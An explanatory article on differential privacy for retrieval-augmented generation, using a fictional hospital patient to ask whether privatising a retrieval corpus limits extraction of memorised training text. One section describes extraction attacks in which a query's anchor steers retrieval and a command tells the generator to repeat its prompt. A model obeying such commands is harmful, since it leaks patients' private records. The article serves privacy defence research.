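# Differentially private retrieval and the extraction of memorised training data

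## Retrieval-augmented generation and the two places sensitive text can sit

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions with a language model by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the model's prompt. It suits organisations such as hospitals and law firms, whose files hold facts absent from the training text of public models. It also creates a privacy problem, because the model can repeat text from its prompt in its answer. One remedy is to apply differential privacy to the documents, which mathematically limits how much any single record can change the system's output. But the model can also sometimes reproduce, word for word, pieces of the text it was trained on. Does applying differential privacy to the documents also limit how much of that training text an attacker can extract?

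### How a model gets its weights

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a set of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions. Pretraining sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights, feeds in real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The developer repeats this over a huge amount of text. For Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the first of three pretraining stages alone used over 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

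Each adjustment to a model's weights during training makes some piece of the training text more probable. For some passages the effect is strong enough that the model will generate the rest when given the right opening words, even though it contains only weights and no copy of the text that a person could open and search.

Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller set of examples, chosen to fit the model to a task. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, has done both stages itself. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system pretrained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of its own patient records and 627 billion tokens of web text, so roughly one token in nine came from a patient's file. It then fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions about real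 patients, such as whether a patient would be back in hospital within 30 days, given the discharge note. That task alone used up to 362,259 notes. Most hospitals do neither, but Lang1 shows that patient notes can be training data at either stage.

### What happens when a query arrives

Some of the work in RAG comes before any question. The operator cuts the documents into chunks and runs each one through an embedding model, a smaller network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name, cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. After that, each query sets off the same sequence:

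1. The system embeds the query, giving it a vector of its own.
2. It scores every document by how close the document's vector lies to the query's, usually with a dot product or the cosine of the angle between them, and ranks the documents by score.
3. It takes the top k. Lewis and colleagues trained with k at five and at ten.
4. It joins those k documents to the query to make one longer prompt.
5. The language model, which in this role goes by the name of generator, computes probabilities for the next token, draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

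The model's weights affect the generated answer whatever the retrieved documents contain. Lewis and colleagues called the document index the system's non-parametric memory and the weights its parametric memory, and showed that both contribute. On one standard set of questions, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. When they gave the generator the words "The Sun" with no documents, it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*.

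Deployed systems depart from the textbook sequence. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, that runs a Qwen3 model on the hospital's own server. It searches internal procedures by vector, much as described above. For the patient's own notes, it doesn't rank by similarity. It lists the signed documents by date, filters out the uninformative ones, and adds up to 20 to the prompt, stopping at 50,000 characters. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe ChatEHR, a tool at Stanford that loads a patient's record directly into the prompt, with the clinician choosing the data sources and the time range. These differences matter less for privacy than they might seem to, because each design puts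 private text in the prompt when the model generates.

### Two routes into an answer

An attacker can extract text from the corpus, the collection that the system searches. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, describe the usual attack as a query in two parts. An anchor on some topic steers the search towards the documents the attacker wants, and a command then tells the generator to repeat what is in its prompt. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six such attacks against fourteen language models and found that the two parts contribute independently, with total leakage close to the product of their contributions. They also found that models better at following instructions, an ability developers work hard to improve, tended to leak more. Text can also leak without an attack, as when a patient's name appears in the answer to an innocent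 question because it was in a retrieved document.

Text memorised in the weights can leak even when no document in the prompt contains it. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, give the example of a model trained on text that included an email header with a person's address. A prompt that resembles the header may lead the model to complete it with the real address.

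A model's answer does not show whether a given string came from its weights or its input. Khaderi and colleagues tested models whose pretraining text included emails from the energy company Enron. They gave the models a retrieval corpus of Wikipedia articles, after checking that it did not contain the Enron addresses and phone numbers they were looking for. Even then, they counted an item as training data only if it appeared nowhere in the model's input at that turn, including the retrieved passages, the conversation so far and the attacker's own message. In their main experiment, this rule excluded between 29% and 53% of the raw matches. Without it, an auditor would have mistaken a lot of text copied from the input for memorised training data.

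Different parties usually fill the model's weights and the retrieval corpus, and at different times. Alibaba's engineers chose the text that shaped Qwen3. The staff of Saint-Luc write the notes that its assistant fetches, and a note that a doctor signs in the morning can be in a prompt the same afternoon. Stanford's earlier chat application offered 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, all trained on data that others had selected. Lang1 is the exception, because one organisation supplied the notes and trained the model on them. The corpus is also easier to change than the weights. An operator can delete a document or swap the whole index, as Lewis and colleagues did to update their system's knowledge, whereas changing what the weights encode requires more training.

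### Notation

Write T for the training set, all the text that anyone used to pretrain or fine-tune the generator, and A for the training algorithm. The weights are then

θ = A(T).

Write C for the corpus, q for the query and G for the generator. Let S be a sanitiser, any procedure that alters or replaces corpus text before it reaches the prompt. The answer is

y = G(θ, q, S(C)).

If the operator sanitises nothing, S(C) is C. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a sanitiser that uses a language model to rewrite the whole corpus once, under differential privacy, into synthetic documents. The system then searches those documents.

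The choice of documents depends on the query, so S(C) in the formula is shorthand for whatever material from the corpus reaches the prompt. Some methods add their privacy noise later, while the system is composing the answer from several drafts, and these fit the formula only loosely. The query q includes any earlier turns of the conversation that the system carries forward. The embedding model has training data of its own, and *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, lists leakage from the model as a risk. The formula omits the embedding model because it ranks documents but supplies no text. A, S and G all involve chance, so the same query can produce different answers on different runs, and any precise statement about privacy has to be about probabilities.

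What the notation does make plain is the order of events. T enters only through θ, and θ is fixed before S does anything.

### Who the attacker is

The basic attacker can send any query and read the answers, but cannot open the corpus, see which documents the system retrieved or inspect the weights. Arzanipour and colleagues call this adversary black-box. An ordinary chatbot user with bad intentions fits this description. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to stop this attacker in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*.

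A stronger attacker has all of that and a copy of the weights θ. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reasonably assume this attacker, because anyone can usually download the generator. The assumption doesn't hold for a hospital that trains its own model and keeps it in-house, unless an insider copies the weights. With θ, the attacker can run G on a private machine, unobserved by the operator, with any prompt and any documents or none, as often as the hardware allows. The attacker can also see the exact probability of each token, whereas a user of the chatbot would see only the words.

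Either attacker may have outside knowledge. Khaderi and colleagues assume their attacker may know the names of people who probably appear in the training data, or fragments of documents such as email headers, but doesn't know whether the model memorised any particular record. That seems a fair assumption in general, since people looking for a record tend to know something about it already.

### One note, four cases

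Suppose a hospital runs an assistant of the Saint-Luc type, and a fictional patient, Anna Verhulst, has a clinical note recording her treatment for hepatitis C. An attacker knows her name and wants the text of the note. There are four possibilities for where the note sits.

- In the corpus only. The hospital indexes the note, and the generator is a downloaded model whose training text never included it. A hospital that takes a model off the shelf and connects it to its records will normally expect to be in this case.
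- In the training set only. Someone trained the generator on a batch of old notes, hers among them, and the assistant now searches nothing except treatment guidelines. The same case arises if the note once leaked onto the web and a developer's crawler picked it up.
- In both. The hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes and then has that model answer questions with the notes in the prompt. This takes no exotic equipment. Griot and colleagues mention that the server behind their assistant can also fine-tune small and medium-sized models.
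- In neither. The note is on paper in a cabinet. The attacker may still land on part of it by luck, or by inference from what is typical of patients like her, so this case shows how well an attacker can do with no access to the note at all.

The cases concern only the text of this one note, but the facts in it may also be recorded elsewhere. Griot and colleagues point out that doctors now have to enter a diagnosis both in their notes and in the structured fields of the record, so the hepatitis C diagnosis may be in the corpus even when the note is not.

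Let S be differentially private with respect to C. The attacker sends queries q₁, …, qₘ, reads the answers y₁, …, yₘ, may or may not hold θ, and guesses the note. In each of the four cases, does the privacy of S limit how much more likely the guess is to be right than it would be without the system? The limit must follow from the privacy guarantee itself. Whether a generator with documents in its prompt happens to repeat less of its training text is a separate question for experiments.

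Some published work on private retrieval settles part of this by assumption. Koga and colleagues assume that the generator's training data and the private corpus are disjoint, which rules out the case where the note is in both. Tang and colleagues treat everything in the training set as public, so they would not count a note in T as secret. Both assumptions are reasonable for a model trained on public web pages, but much harder to justify for a model like Lang1.

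## What differential privacy promises

The hospital could try to protect Anna Verhulst by answering only questions about totals, not about single patients. An attacker can get around this by asking how many patients have hepatitis C, and then how many patients not named Verhulst have it. If the answers are 12 and 11, she has hepatitis C. Dwork and Roth (2014) call this a differencing attack in their standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. Refusing suspicious pairs of questions doesn't solve the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal information, and because in a rich enough query language no algorithm can always recognise such a pair.

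Differential privacy relies on randomness, and any protection that works regardless of what the attacker already knows must do the same. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same question on the same data, but its answers differ between two datasets. Changing one dataset into the other, one record at a time, must change the answer at some step. An attacker who knows that the true dataset is either the one just before or the one just after that step can work out the changed record from the answer.

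### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised procedure that reads a dataset and releases something computed from it, which can be a number, a sentence or a whole synthetic dataset. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ in one record, for instance the hospital's notes with and without Anna's. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set O of possible outputs,

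Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The probabilities come only from M's random choices. The definition includes no assumptions about the attacker, so the guarantee holds even against someone with unlimited computing power who already knows every record except Anna's. Either dataset can be D, so including her note cannot make an output much more or much less likely.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely any output can become because one patient's note is in the data. At ε = 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%. The parameter δ is the probability with which this limit may fail, and the guarantee is called pure differential privacy when δ = 0. δ has to be far smaller than one over the number of records. For example, a mechanism that publishes each of a million notes in full with probability one in a million satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, but on average it publishes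 one complete patient note.

What counts as one record is a choice, and a published ε means little unless we know that choice. Dwork and Roth give the example of a film recommender that could hide any single rating or a viewer's entire history. Hiding the entire history is a much stronger promise. For text, this unit of privacy may be a short sequence of tokens, a document or a person. If the hospital picks the document and Anna has 20 notes, most of which mention her hepatitis, any one note is protected much more strongly than her diagnosis.

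The rule for group privacy gives the difference. To remove n records, remove them one by one, and each removal can multiply the probability by e^ε. A mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy for one record therefore has nε for a group of n. With δ above zero, the group guarantee is

(nε, n·e^((n−1)ε)·δ).

If each note is protected with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the guarantee for a single note looks reasonable. For Anna's 20 notes together, the formula gives ε = 10 and δ ≈ 0.27, which is almost no guarantee. Choosing the person as the unit avoids this calculation, but the operator then has to know whom each record is about, and could easily miss a note in Anna's sister's file that mentions Anna's infection.

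A smaller ambiguity is which datasets count as neighbours. Dwork and Roth define them as datasets that differ by adding or removing one record, while other work uses replacing one record instead. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so pure ε-differential privacy under the add-or-remove definition guarantees only 2ε under the replacement definition.

### Three ways to add the randomness

The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to a numerical answer. The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the true answer. The mechanism draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero, with density (1/(2b))·e^(−|z|/b) and scale b = Δ/ε.

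In a count of hepatitis C patients with one note per patient, one note can change the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1, and at ε = 1 the noise scale is also 1. The true count is 12 with Anna's note in the dataset and 11 without it. Suppose the mechanism releases 13. If her note is there, the noise was 1, which has density ½e⁻¹ ≈ 0.184. If it isn't, the noise was 2, which has density ½e⁻² ≈ 0.068. The ratio is e ≈ 2.72, the maximum that ε = 1 permits, and it is the same for every output of 12 or more. An output of 11.5 is equally likely either way, so the attacker learns nothing from it, and an output of 11 or below is evidence, by the same factor, that her note is absent. The noise also makes the count less accurate. It exceeds 3 in either direction about 5% of the time, which is a nuisance when the count is 12 but hardly matters when it is 12,000.

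Computers store numbers to finite precision, and Dwork and Roth warn that careless rounding can make some outputs possible on one dataset and impossible on its neighbour, which destroys the guarantee. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) use the term "privacy hazards" for the common pitfalls in turning the mathematics into working software.

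The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from the normal distribution. A normal distribution's tails fall off so fast that the ratio between two shifted copies has no upper limit far out, so this mechanism always needs some δ. It scales the noise to Δ₂, the most that one record can move the whole list of answers in ordinary Euclidean distance. A standard deviation of

σ = Δ₂ · √(2(ln(1/δ) + ε)) / ε

is enough, by a formula in Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. For a single count at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ comes to about 5.4. Laplace noise for the same count has a standard deviation of only 1.4, so the Gaussian mechanism is a poor choice there. But suppose that the release consists of 100 counts, and that one record could change all of them by 1. The Laplace mechanism must then cover a total change of 100, which takes a standard deviation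 of 141 per count. The Euclidean distance is only √100 = 10, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 54 will do.

Adding noise makes no sense when the output is a word or a document, and it can be ruinous even for numbers. If a seller's best customer will pay $3.01, a price of $3.02 sells nothing to that customer. The exponential mechanism covers these cases by choosing from a list of candidates. Each candidate r gets a score u(D, r), and the mechanism picks r with probability proportional to

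exp(ε·u(D, r) / (2Δu)),

where Δu is the most that one record can change any score. To choose the commoner of two conditions at ε = 1, with true counts of 0 and 10, the mechanism gives them weights of 1 and e⁵ ≈ 148, and so picks the wrong one about 0.7% of the time. The 2 in the formula is there because a record can change a candidate's own score and also the sum of all the weights, and each change uses up half of ε.

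The list of candidates must not depend on the data. If the candidates were the hospital's own notes and the mechanism released the chosen note word for word, it could release Anna's note only when the dataset contained it. The ratio for that output would be infinite, however random the choice was.

### From ε to belief

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna's note is in the dataset, or odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing an output multiplies those odds by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the note. Pure differential privacy keeps that ratio at or below e^ε. A prior belief p can therefore rise to at most

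e^ε·p / (e^ε·p + 1 − p).

The definition also limits an attacker's chance of guessing text. Let O be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to guess the note correctly. The chance of a correct guess with the note in the dataset is at most e^ε times the chance without it, plus δ. The table shows both calculations at δ = 0, the second for a text that the attacker would guess one time in a million if it were not in the dataset.

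| ε | e^ε | Belief that the note is present, from 1%, at most | Chance of guessing the text, from one in a million, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million |
| 3 | 20.1 | 16.9% | 20 in a million |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 148 in a million |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.55% | 2.2% |

At ε = 10, the guarantee no longer prevents an attacker from being nearly certain whether the note is in the data. It still gives some protection to text that is very hard to guess, since an attacker who began with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it would succeed at most 2.2% of the time. But few hospital secrets are that hard to guess. If an attacker would guess a diagnosis correctly one time in a hundred, the bound exceeds 100% and the guarantee gives no protection.

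Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, describe the same limit as a test with two kinds of error. The attacker sees the output and decides whether the note is in the dataset. Write α for the rate of false alarms and β for the rate of misses. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every possible test on every pair of neighbours satisfies

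α + e^ε·β ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε·α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a given record was in a dataset. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, differential privacy guarantees that an attacker who accepts 5% false alarms will miss at least 86% of the records that are present. If ε rises to 10, it guarantees only that the same attacker will miss at least 0.004%.

These figures are upper bounds. A mechanism with a proven ε of 10 may leak far less than the worst case, because the worst output may be very rare or the worst pair of datasets contrived. Dwork and Roth point out that failing to meet even a loose bound such as ε = 15 can mean anything from a meaningless breach to the exposure of the whole database. So a large ε doesn't show that a system is unsafe, but any confidence in the system has to come from something other than the theorem.

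### What anyone can still learn

Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes now expects him to cost more and may raise his premiums. The study has harmed him, but not by using his record, since it would have reached the same conclusion without him. Differential privacy does not count this as a breach, because a definition that did would rule out learning anything from a study.

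The same goes for Anna. Suppose the hospital's differentially private statistics show that nearly everyone on a certain drug has hepatitis C, and a colleague has seen the drug on her desk. The colleague can conclude that Anna probably has hepatitis C whether or not her note is in the dataset. A differentially private release of the notes also does not protect copies of her diagnosis in the structured fields of her record, on an insurer's server or in a letter. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. No choice of ε and δ supports that promise, because the definition limits the difference that one record makes but not what an attacker knows in total.

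### Computing on a private output

Anyone can further process the output of a differentially private mechanism without weakening its privacy guarantee. Dwork and Roth state as a proposition that if M is (ε, δ)-differentially private and f is any deterministic or random function of its output, then f(M(·)) is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

The proof is short. Fix neighbouring datasets D and D′ and a set O of final outputs. Assume first that f is deterministic, and let R be the set of intermediate outputs that f sends into O. Then f(M(D)) lands in O if and only if M(D) lands in R, so

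Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ O] = Pr[M(D) ∈ R]
≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ
= e^ε · Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ O] + δ.

If f makes random choices, the inequality holds for each fixed set of choices, because f is then deterministic. Averaging over the choices preserves the inequality, provided that their distribution is the same for D and D′.

The proviso is needed because the proof uses the same f on both sides, so f must not depend on the protected data except through M's output. Otherwise f can be as large and complex as we like, and it can contain an encyclopedia or the contents of other databases. A clerk violates the proviso by seeing a noisy count of 13.4, opening the records and publishing the corrected figure. Less obviously, the clerk also violates it by trying several rounding rules and keeping the one that gives the result closest to the true count, because the choice of rule then carries information about the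 records.

The function f could also hold its own copy of Anna's note, obtained elsewhere, and print it whatever M releases. This f is the same for D and D′, so the proof still holds. The combined procedure is differentially private with respect to the dataset, because it prints the note equally often with and without her record there, but this does not protect Anna. The proposition does not apply if we instead compare the actual world with one in which her note never existed anywhere, because f would then differ between the two. A language model that has memorised text is a function of this kind.

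### Many releases

An attacker who can ask the hepatitis question 100 times, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, can average the answers. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is small enough for the attacker to tell 12 from 11 almost every time. Privacy loss accumulates across queries, and the composition theorems are the rules for adding it up.

Basic composition adds the parameters. If the mechanisms M₁, …, Mₘ are (ε₁, δ₁), …, (εₘ, δₘ)-differentially private, then releasing all their outputs is

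(ε₁ + … + εₘ, δ₁ + … + δₘ)-differentially private.

When δ = 0, the ε bounds of independent releases add up. The probability of a series of independent outputs is the product of their probabilities, so the ratio for the series is the product of the individual ratios, each at most e^εᵢ. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of 10, enough to raise a belief from 1% to 99.55%.

That total is correct, but a series of outputs hardly ever reaches it. Steinke works out the case in which each of m releases adds Laplace noise to a count that the record changes by 1. The ratio reaches its maximum only if all m noise values fall on the same side, and for 100 releases the chance of that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In most series some outputs point towards the record's presence and others away from it, and much of the evidence cancels. Allow a small probability δ′ that the evidence piles up anyway, and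 a much better bound becomes possible. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved such a bound in 2010, and Dwork and Roth's textbook presents it under the name of advanced composition. If each of m releases is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the whole series is (ε′, mδ + δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε·√(2m·ln(1/δ′)) + m·ε·(e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, ln(1/δ′) is about 13.8. The first term is 0.1 × √2763 ≈ 5.26, and the second is 10 × 0.105 ≈ 1.05. The total is about 6.3, which keeps the 1% belief below about 85%, except with probability one in a million.

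The square-root bound is smaller than the basic composition bound only over enough releases, each with a small ε. At ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, basic composition gives the smaller total for up to 34 releases. When ε per release is above about 0.69, this version of the square-root formula never gives a smaller total than basic composition, because e^ε − 1 is then larger than 1 and the second term alone exceeds mε. An operator can compute both bounds and use the smaller.

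### Better accounting

The privacy loss Z of an output is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability on D to its probability on D′. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) limits the whole distribution of Z with one parameter, ρ. For outputs drawn from M(D), it requires the average of e^(tZ) to be at most e^(t(t+1)ρ) for every t ≥ 0, which makes large losses about as rare as under Gaussian noise.

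This makes the bookkeeping easy. The ρ values of successive releases simply add. The Gaussian mechanism has ρ = Δ₂²/(2σ²), a mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy has ρ at most ε²/2, and at the end the operator converts the total back with

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ·ln(1/δ)).

Each of the 100 releases has ρ = 0.005, so the sum is 0.5, which converts to ε ≈ 5.8 at δ = 10⁻⁶. This is lower than 6.3 only because the calculation is tighter.

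Kairouz and colleagues derived the best guarantee that holds for every series of m (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanisms, and they constructed mechanisms that meet it exactly. For the running example, it comes to about 4.8. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) finds that advanced composition gives totals 30 to 40% above the optimum, which fits the gap between 6.3 and 4.8. The noise is the same under all these calculations, so reporting 4.8 instead of 10 doesn't make the system safer. But an operator can use the better bound to add less noise or answer more questions under the same guarantee.

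### When the attacker chooses the next question

A chatbot user reads one answer before typing the next question, so the releases are not independent, but the composition theorems still apply. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of each question and each answer, given what came before. The attacker chooses each question using only the earlier answers and perhaps a coin toss, so the probability of that choice is the same under D and D′ and cancels from the ratio of the two products. One factor per answer remains. Each factor compares the same mechanism, with the same question, on two neighbouring datasets, so it is at most e^ε whatever came before. Multiplying the factors gives the basic composition bound again.

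The last step in the proof of advanced composition bounds the total privacy loss. Given any earlier answers, the next loss lies between −ε and ε, and its average is at most ε(e^ε − 1). Azuma's inequality limits how far the sum of such losses is likely to exceed its expected value, even when each loss depends on earlier ones. This gives the square-root term in the bound.

Kairouz and colleagues also let the attacker choose the mechanism and the pair of datasets at every step. Their worst case involves no adaptive choices, so adapting questions to earlier answers cannot make the privacy loss exceed the bound. The theorems require the operator to set the number of releases and the parameters of each in advance, and to use fresh randomness for every release.

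### Releases that cost less

Some sets of releases don't add up. Suppose the hospital splits its notes by ward, each note going to one ward, and publishes a private count for each. Adding or removing one note changes one ward's count and leaves the others alone. Under this parallel composition, if the mechanism for part i is (εᵢ, δᵢ)-differentially private, the total is

(max εᵢ, max δᵢ)

instead of the sum. Thirty wards at ε = 1 cost ε = 1 altogether. Dwork and Roth apply the same reasoning to counts of 10,000 first names in the US census. At ε = 1, with 95% probability, every one of the 10,000 counts is within about 12.2 of the truth.

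Whether the privacy losses of the ward counts add up depends on the unit of privacy. If the unit is the person, and Anna has notes in two wards, removing her changes two counts, so their losses add. If neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another, a swap can also change the counts in two wards. Each note's ward must depend only on that note, since otherwise one note's presence could change which wards other notes are assigned to.

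The sparse vector technique also limits privacy loss when most questions have uninteresting answers. It adds noise once to a threshold and separately to the true answer of each question, reports only whether each noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, and stops at the first yes. For questions of sensitivity 1, noise of scale 2/ε on the threshold and 4/ε on each answer makes the whole run ε-differentially private, however many answers are no. To continue after a yes, the operator starts a new run, which adds to the total privacy loss.

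An operator can also make a single private release, such as a synthetic dataset. Answering later questions from that dataset is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. But the dataset must be good enough to answer questions that nobody has asked yet, whereas a mechanism that waits for each question can tailor its noise to that question.

### Setting a budget

The privacy budget is the total ε and δ that an operator allows over all releases. Composition also applies when different organisations hold data on the same person without knowing of each other. Dwork and Roth imagine a man whose data end up in 10,000 private databases over his lifetime. His total privacy loss stays within ε = 1, except with probability e⁻³², if each database limits itself to ε = 1/801. Without coordinating, the databases could hardly use a larger ε and still protect him against a determined adversary. Dwork and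 Roth consider this limit too strict in practice and suggest that a budget per study or per researcher may be a workable compromise.

Bob's total is finite only because each of the 10,000 databases has a finite ε. If one organisation publishes his record unchanged, that release has no finite ε, and his total has no limit, however careful the other 9,999 are.

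## How retrieved documents are made private, and what each theorem covers

Ordinary RAG has no useful ε. When Anna Verhulst's note is in the prompt, the generator can copy sentences that it would almost never produce otherwise, so the ratio between their probabilities with and without the note can be extremely large.

Most private methods start by splitting the retrieved documents across separate prompts. An ordinary system puts them all into one prompt, where any one of them can change the whole answer. A private system might instead run the generator 50 times, each time with the question and a single document. Removing one document then changes only one of the 50 runs, so the system only has to combine the outputs in a way that hides the effect of any single run. This technique, called sample-and-aggregate, dates from 2007.

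Because the prompt is split, a fact that appears in only one document influences only one run, and the noise hides it. The system can tell a patient which illness 200 other people with the same symptoms had, but it can't report what a doctor wrote about Anna on Tuesday. If the unit of privacy is the person, no differentially private system can do that reliably at a small ε. This rules out much of the Saint-Luc assistant's intended use, since doctors ask it about individual patients.

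The methods differ in when they add randomness. Some add it before the final prompt, so the generator writing the answer receives only privatised text. Others add it to the answer, token by token.

### A synthetic copy of the corpus

DP-SynRAG, the method of Mori and colleagues, rewrites the whole corpus once and then removes the original from the serving system. The settings below are for Medical Synth, their main test, which has 8,000 invented replies from doctors about 100 invented diseases.

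1. A language model picks 10 keywords from each document. The algorithm counts how many documents yielded each word on a public English word list, and adds Gaussian noise to every count.
2. The 500 words with the highest noisy counts each define a cluster. A document joins a cluster if it contains the word, up to a limit of five clusters. The algorithm fills the clusters of the rarer words first, so that documents gather around specific subjects and not around words that appear everywhere.
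3. Each cluster keeps roughly the 80 documents closest to its average embedding. The average and the similarity cut-off are both noisy.
4. For each cluster, the algorithm prompts the model once per document to rephrase that document, and adds up the scores for the next token across all the runs. It draws one token from the total, appends it to every run and repeats, for up to 70 tokens. Each cluster yields one synthetic text.
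5. The model reads the synthetic texts and discards the useless ones, which for Medical Synth means those that name no diagnosis.

The fourth step uses most of the privacy budget. Its scores are logits, the raw numbers a language model converts into probabilities. The model draws a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/τ), where τ is the temperature. DP-SynRAG first limits each document's logits to the range from −c to c and sums them across documents, so adding or removing one document changes any token's total by at most c. The draw is then the exponential mechanism, with the summed logit as the score, c as its sensitivity and ε = 2c/τ. Ordinary token sampling is therefore differentially private without added noise once the logits are limited.

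### What the synthetic corpus costs

Mori and colleagues do their accounting in zCDP, where the ρ values of successive steps add:

ρ = K/(2σₕ²) + L·(εₛ²/8 + 1/(2σₘ²) + (n/2)·(c/τ)²).

K is the number of keywords per document, and σₕ is the noise on the keyword counts. The bracket is the privacy loss for one cluster from choosing the similarity cut-off with budget εₛ, averaging the embeddings with noise σₘ, and writing n tokens. L is the largest number of clusters a document can belong to.

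Because of parallel composition, the privacy loss per cluster is multiplied by L = 5 rather than by 500, the total number of clusters. Anna's note is in at most five clusters, and removing it leaves the others unchanged. This requires that a document's clusters depend only on that document and the noisy keyword list, as they do here.

At ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻³, the total ρ can be 2.20. The keyword counts use 0.1, and dividing the rest among five clusters leaves 0.42 for each. Removing the outliers uses very little of that. Mori and colleagues list 0.009, although the εₛ of 0.4 they also list implies 0.02 alone. Either way, about 0.4 remains for 70 tokens, or just under 0.006 per token. With τ = 1, this gives c ≈ 0.11 and ε ≈ 0.22 per token, so Anna's note can raise the probability of any one token in a cluster by a factor of at most e^0.22, about 1.24.

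The same arithmetic shows how many documents must agree for a fact to appear in the output. After the squeezing, a document adds about 0.11 to the token it favours most and subtracts about 0.11 from the tokens it makes very unlikely, a gap of 0.22. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every document in the cluster favours the same one. With 30 documents, that token still has less than a 1% chance of being chosen, because the other 99,999 together hold nearly all the probability. Its chance reaches 50% with about 53 documents and exceeds 99% with 80.

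Measured accuracy follows much the same pattern. With Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, DP-SynRAG named the right disease 0.7% of the time when at most 30 documents mentioned it, 26% for 30 to 60 documents, 64% for 60 to 90 and 79% for more than 150. Synthetic texts from small clusters tend to be strings of barely connected words. Mori and colleagues regard the failure on rare diseases as inherent in private retrieval, and I see no way around it either, because a system that could reliably name a disease with three patients would reveal something about those three patients.

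The δ of 10⁻³ is far too large for this corpus because it is eight times 1/n, where n is the number of records. This isn't a disaster, since the mechanism doesn't publish whole documents at random, but it makes ε misleadingly low. The same noise at δ = 10⁻⁶ gives ε ≈ 13.2.

### Why later questions are free

Once the synthetic corpus exists, searching it, putting its texts in a prompt and generating an answer are all post-processing, so the total ε stays at 10 however many questions are asked.

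*From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting in RAG, adds the condition that the system must never access the raw corpus when answering queries. An operator could easily break this condition, for instance by falling back on the original notes whenever the synthetic search finds no good match. If the operator keeps to it, information lost in the rewriting is unavailable for every later query.

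Updates are harder because each rerun is another release about the old documents, and the privacy losses add up under composition. Computing time is a modest obstacle, since building the Medical Synth corpus took about 41 minutes on one graphics processor. Mori and colleagues suggest rerunning only the clusters that new documents affect, but the old documents in those clusters still incur further privacy loss. If a hospital rebuilt everything nightly at the same settings, a note present for 30 nights would have a total ρ of 66, which converts to ε ≈ 109.

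### What the synthetic corpus preserves

On Medical Synth, at ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻³, DP-SynRAG named the right disease in 61 to 67% of cases, depending on which of three models the system used. Without privacy, the same models scored 85 to 87%. Without retrieval they scored 0%, because the diseases don't exist outside the corpus. Two earlier methods for writing private synthetic text also scored 0%. Their output resembled the corpus in general but lost the disease names.

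On SearchQA, a set of quiz questions with web snippets as the corpus, DP-SynRAG scored 85 to 91%, compared with 92 to 95% without privacy and 66 to 88% without retrieval. The scores without retrieval show that models already know many of the quiz answers.

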